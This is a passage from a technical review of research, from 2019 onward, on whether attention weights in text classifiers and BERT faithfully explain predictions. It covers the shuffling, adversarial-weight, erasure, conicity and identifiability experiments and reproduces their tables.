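The exception also casts some doubt on the correlation experiment. For the summaries predicted to be diabetic, the mean τ between attention and gradients was 0.38, almost the same as for the film reviews. Jain and Wallace found relatively good agreement in this dataset after accounting for how well gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other. But the raw correlation, computed over texts averaging nearly 1,900 words, didn't distinguish the one class where the weights clearly mattered. One would expect this if a few words decide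 the label and the rest add noise.

### What Jain and Wallace conceded

Jain and Wallace listed several limits of their study besides the noise in τ. They said it is subjective how strong a correlation must be before attention counts as an explanation. They also examined only a few types of attention, mostly with recurrent encoders, and did not examine translation.

Jain and Wallace made two further concessions about their search for alternative weights. First, the attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights that the search found. A main criticism in Wiegreffe and Pinter's (2019) reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, was that the search separated the weights from the rest of the model. Second, a prediction may have several good explanations. If "waste of time" and "leave the theater" would each be enough for a negative label, moving the weight from one phrase to the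 other leaves the output unchanged, even though the first heatmap may correctly show what the classifier used. Jain and Wallace thought that a model should then highlight all plausible explanations, but accepted that others might be satisfied with one sufficient explanation.

This second concession has less force against the shuffles. Random reassignment mostly moves the large weights to words like "the" and "was", which no reader would consider sufficient for a label, and seldom to another good piece of evidence. If the output stays the same, the evidence must have been in the encoded vectors at those positions, and it is a mistake to infer from the heatmap that it was located at the shaded words.

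### Hospital notes

A misleading heatmap matters more in a hospital than on a film website, so Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) repeated the experiments on medical records in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*. They used intensive care notes to predict readmission within 30 days, death within a year and 25 types of illness. They also used records from 7,174 patients who had hip or knee replacements to predict readmission for complications.

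The results matched the earlier pattern. Attention correlated more weakly with gradients for LSTM encoders (0.24 to 0.49) than for encoders that process each word separately (0.55 to 0.89). In most cases, shuffled or adversarial weights left the predictions unchanged.

They also ran a new experiment in which they replaced the LSTM's attention weights at test time with weights from a logistic regression, a simple linear model that ignores word order. The regression learned one coefficient for each word in the vocabulary, and they passed the absolute values of these coefficients through a softmax to get the substitute weights. A word's score is the same in every sentence, so these weights ignore context. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

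| Task | LSTM without attention | LSTM with learned weights | Substitute weights at test time | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Knee complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hip complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Type of illness | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

Adding attention improved performance on every task by 8 to 13 points. But the notes were thousands of words long, and averaging over all positions may help an LSTM with such long texts whatever the weights are. The comparison doesn't separate this benefit from the benefit of the learned weights.

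The substitute weights often differed considerably from the learned ones, yet in most tasks using them reduced performance only slightly. Jain and colleagues took this as another reason not to treat attention weights as explanations. But on the task of classifying types of illness, the substitution lost five of the eight points gained by attention, so the learned weights there contributed something that a fixed score for each word could not replace. The apparent gain on knee complications, though, rests on only 48 test patients who had complications.

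### Removing inputs to the attention layer

All of these experiments compare attention weights with the importance of words. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set a lower standard: they disregarded everything before the attention layer and tested whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the encoded vectors that this layer receives. A classifier could pass this test and still produce misleading heatmaps, since an encoded vector may contain information from many words. Failing the test would further weaken the case for heatmaps.

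To erase an encoded vector, they set its attention weight to zero, divided the remaining weights by their sum so that the weights again added up to one, and reran only the classification layer. Without this renormalisation, the weighted average would shrink towards zero, producing vectors of a kind that never occurred in training. In the three-word example, erasing "waste" leaves weights of 0.090 and 0.245, which become 0.27 and 0.73, and the output rises from 0.02 to 0.22.

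They trained 24 models, six designs on each of four datasets. The models classified questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp into five or ten rating levels. Three designs followed Yang and colleagues in applying attention first to words and then to sentences, and for these the researchers erased whole sentences. The other three applied attention once, to all the words of the text.

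Serrano and Smith's first test compared the item with the highest attention weight to another item picked at random. They erased each in turn and measured the change in the output as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label distributions before and after. In the vast majority of cases, the top item had the larger effect. The exceptions were mostly near-ties, where the two items had similar weights and similar effects. This result favours attention, but even when the top item had 0.4 more attention than the random one, the difference between their effects was often close to zero.

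They then counted how often an erasure changed the predicted label. The following percentages are for the designs that apply attention to sentences after a recurrent encoder.

| Dataset | Only the top sentence changes the label | Only the random sentence does | Both do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
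| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

When only one of the two erasures changed the label, it was usually the erasure of the top sentence. But in at least 84% of the texts, neither erasure changed the label. Serrano and Smith attributed this partly to repetition. For example, several sentences of a question may each show that it is about sport. They still found the result surprising because these texts typically have about ten sentences or fewer.

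### Removing items until the label changes

If several items support a label together, a test has to remove several of them. Serrano and Smith's second test therefore erased items from the highest attention weight down until the label changed. If the ranking is good, the label should change after few removals. The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set of items whose removal changes the label, but finding that set means trying every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional item.

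They instead compared attention with three other rankings. One was random, one used the gradient of the model's confidence in its label with respect to each attention weight, and one multiplied this gradient by the weight. They did not claim that any of these rankings was correct. They needed only one that often changed the label with fewer removals, since this would prove that the items at the top of the attention ranking were not the smallest set that mattered.

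An invented review of four sentences shows how ranking by attention can take more removals to change the label than ranking by gradient. The attention weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the sentences contribute scores of 0.2, −1, 4 and −1. The weighted average of the scores is 0.48, so the label is positive. In order of attention, the test first removes a sentence that hardly matters and then one that counts against the label. The label changes only with the third removal, which takes out the sentence that scores 4. With two classes, the gradient with respect to a weight is proportional to the sentence's score, so the gradient ranking removes that sentence first and changes the label immediately. Attention weights are never negative and contain no information about which label an item supports.

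On the real data, attention usually needed fewer removals than a random order, but often many more than the gradient. In ten of the sixteen models with encoders, the gradient ranking found a smaller set than the attention ranking for more than half of the test texts. In all sixteen, the gradient ranking found the smaller set for at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Multiplying the gradient by the attention weight often reduced the number of removals slightly further, so the weights added some information.

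In 14 of the 24 models, erasing the item with the highest attention changed the label more often than erasing the item with the highest gradient. The gradient ranking's overall advantage came from texts that required several removals before the label changed. Attention may therefore be better for finding the single most influential sentence, though the gradient would usually be better for finding the set of sentences behind a label.

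For some model designs, none of the rankings gave short explanations. When the model applied attention directly to words after a recurrent encoder, the test often had to remove a large fraction of a text's words before the label changed. Softmax typically gives high weights to only a few words, so the test also had to remove many words with tiny weights. A heatmap of such a text would show a few dark words, but removing all of them would not change the label.

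*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reused the test with the same three rankings but deleted the words themselves from the input. This version measures how important the words are to the whole model, which is closer to what a heatmap is meant to show.

### The reach of the encoder

Serrano and Smith varied the encoder to find out why they could remove so many attention weights before the model's predicted label changed. Their recurrent encoders could carry information across the whole text. A convolutional encoder limited each word's vector to information from that word and the two words on either side, and some models had no encoder.

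In models that apply attention to words, the label changed much earlier with a convolutional encoder than with a recurrent one, and earlier still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as the gradient or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's finding that attention correlates well with importance when the encoder handles each word separately. The two pairs of researchers used different tests and mostly different data, so their agreement is good evidence that recurrent encoders spread the information that determines the label over many positions.

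An obvious remedy is to leave out the encoder. Doing so lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 6.4 percentage points compared with the recurrent version, with the largest loss on Amazon reviews. The remedy is also incomplete, because even without an encoder, ranking by the product of gradient and attention often required fewer removals than ranking by attention alone.

Serrano and Smith acknowledged that their test suits classification better than translation or text generation, which have so many possible outputs that removing almost any item might change the result. The test also counts an item as important only if it affects the winning label, although an item with a large weight may have influenced the probability of another label. They tested only the final attention layer and did not examine the multi-headed attention of models such as BERT.

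### "Not an explanation" or "a noisy predictor"

Jain and Wallace concluded that standard attention does not meaningfully explain predictions, and that nobody should use it as if it did. Serrano and Smith wrote that attention "noisily predicts" the importance of a model's components but is "by no means a fail-safe indicator". The evidence in both papers supports this second, weaker conclusion. A noisy predictor would produce a τ of 0.37, and it would give the most weight to a sentence that usually matters more than a random one but seldom changes the label.

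The stronger conclusion also requires assuming that weights explain an output only if very different weights would have changed it. Without this assumption, the adversarial heatmaps show only that the output does not determine the weights, and the original weights could still be a fair record of what the classifier used. Jain and Wallace's more careful wording is closer to their results. They wrote that one cannot conclude that a model made a prediction because it attended to the inputs in a specific way, and that transparency from attention is questionable "especially when a complex encoder is used".

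For someone looking at a single heatmap, the two conclusions differ less than they seem to. A noisy predictor can be useful in a survey of thousands of predictions, such as a search for words that a classifier relies on too much, because the errors may average out. It cannot justify a decision about one patient, because the heatmap doesn't show whether the weights are right in that case. Serrano and Smith drew the same practical conclusion as Jain and Wallace, that attention weights should not be used to justify a decision.

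Later researchers have mostly cited the two papers for the weaker claim. For example, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) cites both for the statement that raw attention "is not always faithful to model decisions". Others tried to improve attention. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposals that followed Jain and Wallace's critique, including sparser weights and extra training objectives meant to tie each encoded vector more closely to its own word.

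## The reply of August 2019 and its stricter tests

The case against attention as an explanation depended heavily on the experiments with alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter, both then at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought these experiments proved little. They first argued this in a blog post, and followed it in August 2019 with a full paper and four tests of their own. They found it convincing that attention correlates only weakly with gradient importance and leave-one-out, and did not analyse those results further.

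### Weights without an attention layer

Their main objection was that attention weights depend on the rest of the model. The attention layer computes them, and training adjusts its settings together with those of the encoder and the output layer. Jain and Wallace's search bypassed this calculation and put new weights directly into the average, without finding a model that would produce them. In the review containing "what a waste of time", it moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was". A real attention layer could do this only if its settings scored the vector for that "was" above the vector for "waste", and the same settings would apply to every word in the 25,000 training reviews.

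The search was also easy. An average IMDB review has 179 words, so the search could choose 179 weights, which only had to add up to one and keep the model's single output number within 0.01 of its original value. The search also started over for each review. Wiegreffe and Pinter were therefore not surprised that it succeeded, and they pointed out that shuffling the weights had changed predictions much more on the CNN news questions, which have many possible answers.

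This objection is stronger against the adversarial weights than against the shuffles. Jain and Wallace had called the adversarial weights "equally plausible explanations", but an attention layer might never produce them, which makes them poor alternatives to the weights that a trained layer did produce. The shuffles support a simpler claim, that the output often hardly depends on which positions get the large weights. This claim holds whatever weights the attention layer can produce.

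### "An explanation" and "the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that finding another explanation does not make the original one false. In their view, people use attention scores as "an explanation", not "the explanation". Many different weighted averages of an LSTM's encoded vectors may lead to the same label, but the model still computed one particular set of weights with a component trained for that purpose.

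The strength of this objection depends on the kind of explanation someone wants. If the explanation only has to be plausible, a second one does no harm, and the way to evaluate it is to ask people, which Jain and Wallace had not done. For faithful explanations, Wiegreffe and Pinter largely accepted the requirement they were criticising. They wrote that if a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, analysing its attention does not reveal how it gets from input to output. They only denied that anyone had yet demonstrated such a model, and one of their tests tried to build one.

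### Uniform weights

The tests used six of the earlier two-class tasks and the same LSTM design. (A seventh task, on tweets about drug side effects, dropped out because some of the tweets were no longer available.) The results are F1 scores for the positive class,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of positive predictions that are correct and R is the share of positive cases that the classifier finds.

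If a classifier performs about as well without learned attention weights, there is little point in using them to explain its predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained a second version of each classifier that gave every encoded vector the same weight.

| Task | Learned weights | Uniform weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes or not | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.069 |
| Chronic or acute anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.039 |
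| IMDB film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.023 |
| Single sentences, positive or negative (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.009 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.008 |
| AG News articles | 0.964 | 0.960 | 0.004 |

Learned weights added less than one point on the last three tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and dropped the news articles and newsgroup posts from the remaining tests. They kept SST as a borderline case, although its gain was almost the same as that on the newsgroup posts.

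They argued that if altering the weights doesn't change predictions on such tasks, this is no evidence against attention on tasks that need it. This is reasonable, and it rules out some of the most striking examples, since the newsgroup posts had shown the lowest correlations. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to use a heatmap of a newsgroup post, because the argument also implies that the weights would explain nothing there. The test also has the same gap as Yang and colleagues' comparison with equal weights: a classifier that has learned weights may still depend on them, even if the task doesn't require them.

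### Eight random seeds

A neural network starts training from random settings, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different models. Jain and Wallace had measured how far they could alter the attention weights without changing the output, but not how much the weights vary between ordinary runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained eight models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting settings, and measured how much their attention weights differed from the original model's.

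The weights were surprisingly stable across seeds on SST, but varied a good deal on the discharge summaries labelled as not diabetic. This makes the very different weights that the adversarial search found for those summaries less impressive, since changing the seed can also produce a very different heatmap.

The earlier work lacked this comparison, but its results can count against attention as well as for it. In the slides for their conference talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter required faithful attention weights to be hard to manipulate, and said that weights which vary between trained models with similar predictions "might be bad for explanation". The heatmaps for the non-diabetic summaries fail that standard even without an adversary, because someone who retrained the classifier could get a different apparent reason for the same label.

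### Training an adversarial model

To answer their own main objection, Wiegreffe and Pinter looked for a complete model whose attention layer produces different weights on all texts. They took an ordinarily trained base model, b, and trained an adversary, a, with the same design but its own encoder, attention layer and output layer. For each text, the loss was

L = TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

The first term penalises the adversary for departing from the base model's output. The second rewards it for attention weights that differ from the base model's, and λ sets the size of the reward. The formula does not include the correct labels, so the adversary learns its predictions only from the base model.

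If the adversary puts all its attention on a word that the base model gave a weight of 0.001, the KL divergence is log(1/0.001), or about 6.9. With λ at 0.001, this divergence lowers the loss by 0.0069, so the shift reduces the total loss only if it changes the output by less than that. But the adversary can't shift its attention for one review alone, because any change to its parameters also affects its attention weights and outputs on other reviews.

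The next table shows, for each task, the adversary with the highest F1 score among those whose average Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) from the base weights was above 0.4. The highest possible JSD is 0.69. Choosing the adversaries by test score slightly inflates their F1 scores.

| Task | F1 of base model | F1 of adversary | Mean change in output | Mean JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
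| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

All four adversaries did about as well as the original models. This largely answers, in Jain and Wallace's favour, the complaint that nobody had shown a model that would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledged that they had confirmed that adversarial distributions exist for LSTM models in some classification tasks. They added that this should give pause to anyone hoping to find the one true, faithful interpretation of a model in its attention weights.

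They did find that a trained adversary can change attention less freely than the earlier search, which treated each text individually. One example is a phrase from a film review, "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", which every model scored above 0.998 for positive. The search had moved all the attention to one arbitrary word, but the adversary could shift it only part of the way, and several words kept weights above 0.1.

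The gap was sometimes narrower than in this example. The full results in their appendix include an IMDB adversary, trained with λ at 0.001, that reached an average JSD of 0.615 and an F1 of 0.905. Its heatmaps therefore had little in common with the base model's, yet it labelled reviews just as well.

### The trade-off curve

Wiegreffe and Pinter varied λ to produce a series of adversaries, then plotted the distance between the two models' attention weights on the horizontal axis and the change in output on the vertical axis. If the curve rises steeply from the start, even a modest change in attention substantially changes the output, which supports attention as a faithful explanation. If the curve stays low and rises only towards the end, the weights are easy to manipulate.

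The figures for IMDB show the second shape:

| λ | Mean JSD | Mean change in output | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.043 | 0.011 | 0.906 |
| 0.0008 | 0.405 | 0.014 | 0.906 |
| 0.001 | 0.615 | 0.022 | 0.905 |
| 0.005 | 0.691 | 0.038 | 0.888 |

When λ is zero, the adversary is trained only to imitate the base model, and its output still differs by 0.011 because the imitation is imperfect. Moving the attention weights more than half of the possible distance from the base model's adds only 0.003 to this difference. Going from there to almost completely different weights adds another 0.016 and lowers F1 by nearly two points.

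Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that most of their curves have this convex shape and support the claim that attention is easily manipulated. They still called the earlier results a considerable exaggeration, because the earlier search, run separately on each text, had reached the same distances with much smaller changes in output than any trained model could. On SST, attention could differ greatly with almost no additional change in output, which was 0.032 when training did not push attention to differ and 0.039 at a JSD of 0.624.

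For summaries predicted to indicate diabetes, however, the curve was close to the steep shape, which agrees with the exception that Jain and Wallace had found in the same class. At the far end of the curves, with λ at 0.01 and attention about as different from the original as it can be, the diabetes adversary's F1 score fell to 0.643, well below the 0.706 achieved with uniform weights. The corresponding IMDB adversary still scored 0.885, slightly above the uniform version. The diabetes classifier thus needed large weights on roughly the right words, whereas an IMDB classifier could perform well with large weights on almost any words.

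### Lending the weights to a simpler model

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They built a simple classifier like Jain and Wallace's averaging models, which process each word separately, and gave it attention weights fixed in advance for each text. They called these weights guides and compared four kinds: uniform weights, weights the simple model learned itself, weights from the base LSTM, and weights from the adversaries trained with λ = 0.001. The scores are again F1.

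| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Base LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the simple model performed better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. With the LSTM's weights, it even beat an LSTM with uniform weights, by 0.905 to 0.879 on IMDB. So on these tasks, emphasising the right words helped more than using an encoder that takes account of context. The weights can't be arbitrary if they improve another model this much.

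The adversarial weights performed worse than uniform weights on both film-review datasets. Wiegreffe and Pinter reasoned that truly alternative weights should guide a model as well as the original ones do. They concluded that in ordinary training the attention layer learns something meaningful about words and labels that an adversary cannot easily reproduce.

The anemia result is an exception. There the adversary's weights were as good as the original ones, and the adversary matched the base model's F1 of 0.938, so by the rule just given its weights are a true alternative. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed the result to the large share of positive cases and to a handful of telltale words that are hard to replace. They suggested that these factors had kept the anemia adversary closer to the base model, with an average JSD of about 0.58 compared with more than 0.61 elsewhere.

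The length of the texts makes that gap a more credible explanation for the difference between success and failure than its size suggests. If the base model puts all its attention on one telltale word and the adversary leaves 6% there, the JSD is 0.58. In a discharge summary of 2,188 words, the average length in this task, 6% is still about 130 times an equal share, so the weights still point to the right word. If this is what happened, a high JSD doesn't guarantee that two heatmaps show different reasons, which would weaken some of Jain and Wallace's evidence along with the outlier.

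On the diabetes data, the adversary's weights were worse guides than the LSTM's but better than uniform weights. The adversary also had a lower F1 than its base model, 0.690 against 0.775. The film texts therefore provide the clearest evidence that an adversary can imitate the predictions without finding useful words.

### Useful weights and faithful weights

The test with guides shows whether the heavily weighted words are informative about the label. It does not measure faithfulness, because a faithful explanation has to be about one particular model, and many things unconnected with the LSTM would pass the test. A person could supply good guides by marking the telling words in each review. A logistic regression very probably could too; its word scores had worked nearly as well as learned attention in the hospital experiments of Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves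 described what the weights encode as a measure of word importance "which is not model-dependent". In their conference slides, they recommended guides as a way to judge the correlation between words and output.

The LSTM's encoder adds to the problem because it mixes information between words. Success in the simple model can show that "waste" is a useful word, but the LSTM's prediction may have relied on evidence from a different part of the text.

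The adversarial weights also fail partly because of how they were trained. The KL term rewards the adversary for attending to words that get little weight in the base model. If the base model attends to informative words, the adversary learns to attend to uninformative ones, and a model that cannot use context is bound to predict poorly from these.

The IMDB result also gives some support to the case against attention as explanation. The adversarial LSTM scored 0.905, while the simple model scored only 0.700 with the same attention weights. Either the LSTM's encoder had moved the evidence to the positions with large weights, or the small weights left on informative words were enough. In both cases, a heatmap would have misled a reader even though the classifier worked well. Ordinary training doesn't push a model toward such weights, so the result doesn't show that the base model's heatmaps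 are equally misleading, but it does show that a model can predict well when its attention weights don't fall on the relevant words.

### Revisions and a joint paper

Jain and Wallace uploaded a revised version of their paper on 8 May 2019, after an online discussion of the blog post and before the full reply appeared. The revision limited the main claims to models with a bidirectional LSTM encoder and specified that they concerned faithful explanations. It replaced an earlier version's claim that alternative attention weights "often have no effect on model output" with a claim of "modest effects". It also made the two concessions about the adversarial search, on unlikely weights and on multiple explanations. Jain and Wallace thanked Pinter and Wiegreffe, but kept the abstract's conclusion that standard attention does not provide meaningful explanations.

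The August paper addressed this revised version, so the two pairs already disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter in turn thanked Jain and Wallace for taking part in the discussion and for releasing code that made their experiments quick to reproduce. They did not claim that attention is a faithful explanation. In AIhub's *Explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they warned against "a one-size-fits-all stance" and encouraged researchers to run the tests on their own model and task.

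Both pairs had relied on experiments, and Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, found that neither had given its position a solid theoretical foundation. They also note that other researchers later challenged the part of the case that both pairs accepted, rejecting agreement between explanation methods as a standard of quality when nobody knows the correct explanation.

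The four researchers then wrote *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) together. They call it misleading to present a heatmap of attention weights over the original words as an explanation of a prediction, because the encoder mixes information from all the words. They cite papers from both sides of the dispute in support.

They still used attention weights in their own method, where scores from one model help choose a short passage from each text and a separate classifier trains only on those passages. The scores "need not faithfully identify" what the first model used, as long as they help select text from which the second model can predict the label.

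## Why attention weights diverge from importance, 2019–2026

The joint paper put the blame on the encoder, which mixes information about other words into the vector at each position. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how far this mixing goes in BERT, where each of twelve layers mixes the vectors again. They used gradients to estimate the share of word i in the vector at position j:

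cᵢⱼ = ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ / Σₖ ‖∂eⱼ/∂xₖ‖

Here xᵢ is the input vector of token i (a word or piece of a word), and eⱼ is the vector at position j after a given layer. The texts averaged 58 tokens. A token's own input accounted for a median of 30.6% of its vector after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, the largest share came from a different token.

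A share of 10.7% is still about six times an equal share among 58 tokens. A linear transformation of the last layer's vectors, followed by a search for the nearest input vector in the same text, recovered 93% of the tokens. A heatmap of BERT's attention therefore usually shades a position that one can still match to the right word, but most of the vector at that position comes from other words. Nearby words contributed the most on average, so the evidence behind a shaded word may often be close to it. These shares are themselves based on gradients, so they have the weaknesses of any first-order approximation.

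### Nearly parallel vectors

When every vector contains much of the same context, the vectors may also come to resemble one another. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this resemblance using conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all of them:

conicity(V) = (1/m) Σᵢ cos(vᵢ, v̄), with v̄ = (1/m) Σⱼ vⱼ

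A conicity of 1 means that all m vectors point in the same direction. Two invented pairs of encoded vectors show why this matters. The output layer, with θ = (1, −1), is from the "waste of time" example.

| Encoded vectors | Conicity | Output with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Output with weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−4, 1) and (−4, −1) | 0.97 | 0.008 | 0.039 |
| (−4, 1) and (−1, −4) | 0.71 | 0.015 | 0.900 |

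Swapping the weights of the nearly parallel pair leaves the prediction confidently negative, while swapping those of the second, perpendicular pair reverses the label. The perpendicular pair still has a conicity of 0.71, because each vector makes up half of the mean. For m perpendicular vectors of equal length, conicity is 1/√m, or about 0.07 for a review of 179 words, so a conicity value is meaningful only when compared with a baseline for texts of the same length.

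Mohankumar and colleagues provided such a baseline by computing the conicity of randomly oriented vectors. For IMDB reviews it was 0.08, compared with 0.69 for the vectors encoded by an ordinary LSTM. Across all their datasets, the LSTM's conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. This high conicity explains much of the earlier result that shuffling attention weights hardly changes the output, since any weighted average of nearly parallel vectors points in nearly the same direction.

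They then built two LSTMs with less similar vectors. The Orthogonal LSTM removes from each new vector ĥₜ whatever it shares with the sum of the earlier ones:

hₜ = ĥₜ − ((ĥₜ · rₜ) / (rₜ · rₜ)) rₜ, with rₜ = h₁ + … + hₜ₋₁

The Diversity LSTM keeps the usual design but adds λ × conicity to the training loss, with λ between 0.1 and 0.5. The next table gives conicity and accuracy (in per cent) for some of the datasets. The last column is for a model that processes each word separately.

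| Dataset | Conicity, ordinary | Conicity, Diversity | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Diversity | Accuracy, Orthogonal | Accuracy, no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.50 | 0.05 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 87.9 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.08 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 87.1 | 85.4 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.56 | 0.12 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 76.5 | 75.4 |
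| CNN news questions | 0.45 | 0.06 | 63.1 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 37.4 |

In both new models, shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more than in the ordinary LSTM, and Serrano and Smith's removal test needed far fewer removals to change the label in several datasets. In the Diversity LSTM, the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews and from 0.80 to 0.89 on IMDB, but fell from 0.58 to 0.51 on SNLI. The many unimportant words affect these Pearson correlations less than they would affect Kendall's τ. In Yelp reviews, where punctuation makes up 11.0% of tokens, its share of attention fell from 28.6% in the ordinary LSTM to 3.1%.

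This is better evidence than a correlation between conicity and shuffling would be, because Mohankumar and colleagues changed the conicity and observed the effect. But they may also have changed how much context the vectors carry, since vectors that share less with their predecessors probably carry less of it. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of parallel vectors from the effect of mixing. The IMDB row fits this suspicion, since the Diversity LSTM did barely better there than the model without context, but on Amazon reviews and the CNN questions it kept most of the benefit of context.

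Conicity also cannot explain every case. The ordinary LSTM's conicity was higher on the diabetes notes than on Amazon reviews, yet attention weights had mattered a great deal for notes the model classified as diabetic. Because conicity is an average, here over almost 1,900 positions, two or three distinctive vectors barely change it, and those vectors may have decided the label.

Annotators preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps to the ordinary LSTM's in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the dataset, but their preferences measure only how plausible the heatmaps are. The heatmaps also explain only the new model, so they don't help anyone who has to explain an LSTM already in use.

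### Long vectors and short vectors

A weighted average depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their weights. In the "waste of time" example, the vectors for "waste", "of" and "time" have lengths of 4.12, 2 and 1. Multiplying each length by its attention weight gives 2.74, 0.18 and 0.245. "Time" has 24% of the attention but only 8% of their sum, which is much closer to its small leave-one-out importance.

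Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, applied this idea to BERT, where each layer contains twelve attention heads. A head computes one set of weighted averages, and its output at position i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (x Wⱽ + bⱽ) Wᴼ

The function f uses learned parameters to transform each word's vector before the attention head includes it in its weighted sum. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring a word's contribution by the length ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ instead of by the attention weight αᵢⱼ alone.

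Many of BERT's attention heads give very large weights to the marker that separates two passages in the input, although altering those weights barely affects BERT's predictions. A heatmap of the weights would show the marker as the most important item in the text. Across 992 Wikipedia extracts, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the marker's weight and the length of its transformed vector. When the weight is large, the vector it multiplies tends to be short, so the marker adds little to the head's output. This supports an earlier guess that a head places its weight on the marker when it has no relevant information to collect.

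For ordinary words, attention weight and the length of the transformed vector were almost uncorrelated (−0.06), so the weights alone are less misleading there. But more common words tended to have shorter transformed vectors. Frequency rank had a rank correlation of 0.75 with vector length and only 0.06 with weight. BERT thus reduces the influence of words like "the" mainly through their vectors, and a display of weights does not show this reduction.

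Kobayashi and colleagues also studied translation, where the practice of displaying attention began. They trained a German-to-English transformer, matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight or the largest weighted length, and compared the matches with human alignments. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for weighted lengths. That layer also had the largest average contribution, so a user could have identified it without human alignments. The error rate measures agreement with people, so it does not directly test faithfulness.

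A large contribution does not necessarily affect the prediction either. In the simple classifier, a long vector perpendicular to θ adds nothing to the output. In a transformer, other vectors may cancel it, or later layers may not use it.

### Identical output from different weights

Jain and Wallace allowed their alternative weights to change the output by up to 0.01. Some alternatives don't change it at all. In the three-word example, the scores of −5 for "waste", −2 for "of" and −1 for "time" have a weighted average of −3.75 with the original weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. Weights of 0.585, 0.410 and 0.005 also give exactly −3.75, although "of" now has more than four times as much attention and "time" has almost none.

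Brunner and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers, and a stronger one, because it concerns a head's whole output vector. Write the transformed vectors of a text as the rows of a matrix T, so that a row of attention weights a produces the output aT. The head passes every word through a bottleneck of dᵥ numbers (64 in BERT), so T has at most dᵥ independent rows. If the text has more words than that, some rows are combinations of others, and there are changes ã to the weights for which

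ãT = 0, and therefore (a + ã)T = aT

The new weights must also sum to one and stay non-negative. The first condition removes one more degree of freedom. The second is usually easy to meet with a small enough ã, because softmax weights are always positive. For a text of n tokens, the weights can therefore change in at least n − dᵥ − 1 independent directions without affecting the output. For 128 tokens in BERT, that number is 63.

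Two objections limit what follows from this. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the proof starts from finished weights and ignores how the head computes them. The size of the vectors used in that computation restricts which weights are possible, so some of the alternative weights may never occur. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made much the same complaint about Jain and Wallace's search. The second objection is that anyone with access to the model can look up the attention weights without inferring them from the output, so the existence of alternatives doesn't make the actual weights a false record of the calculation.

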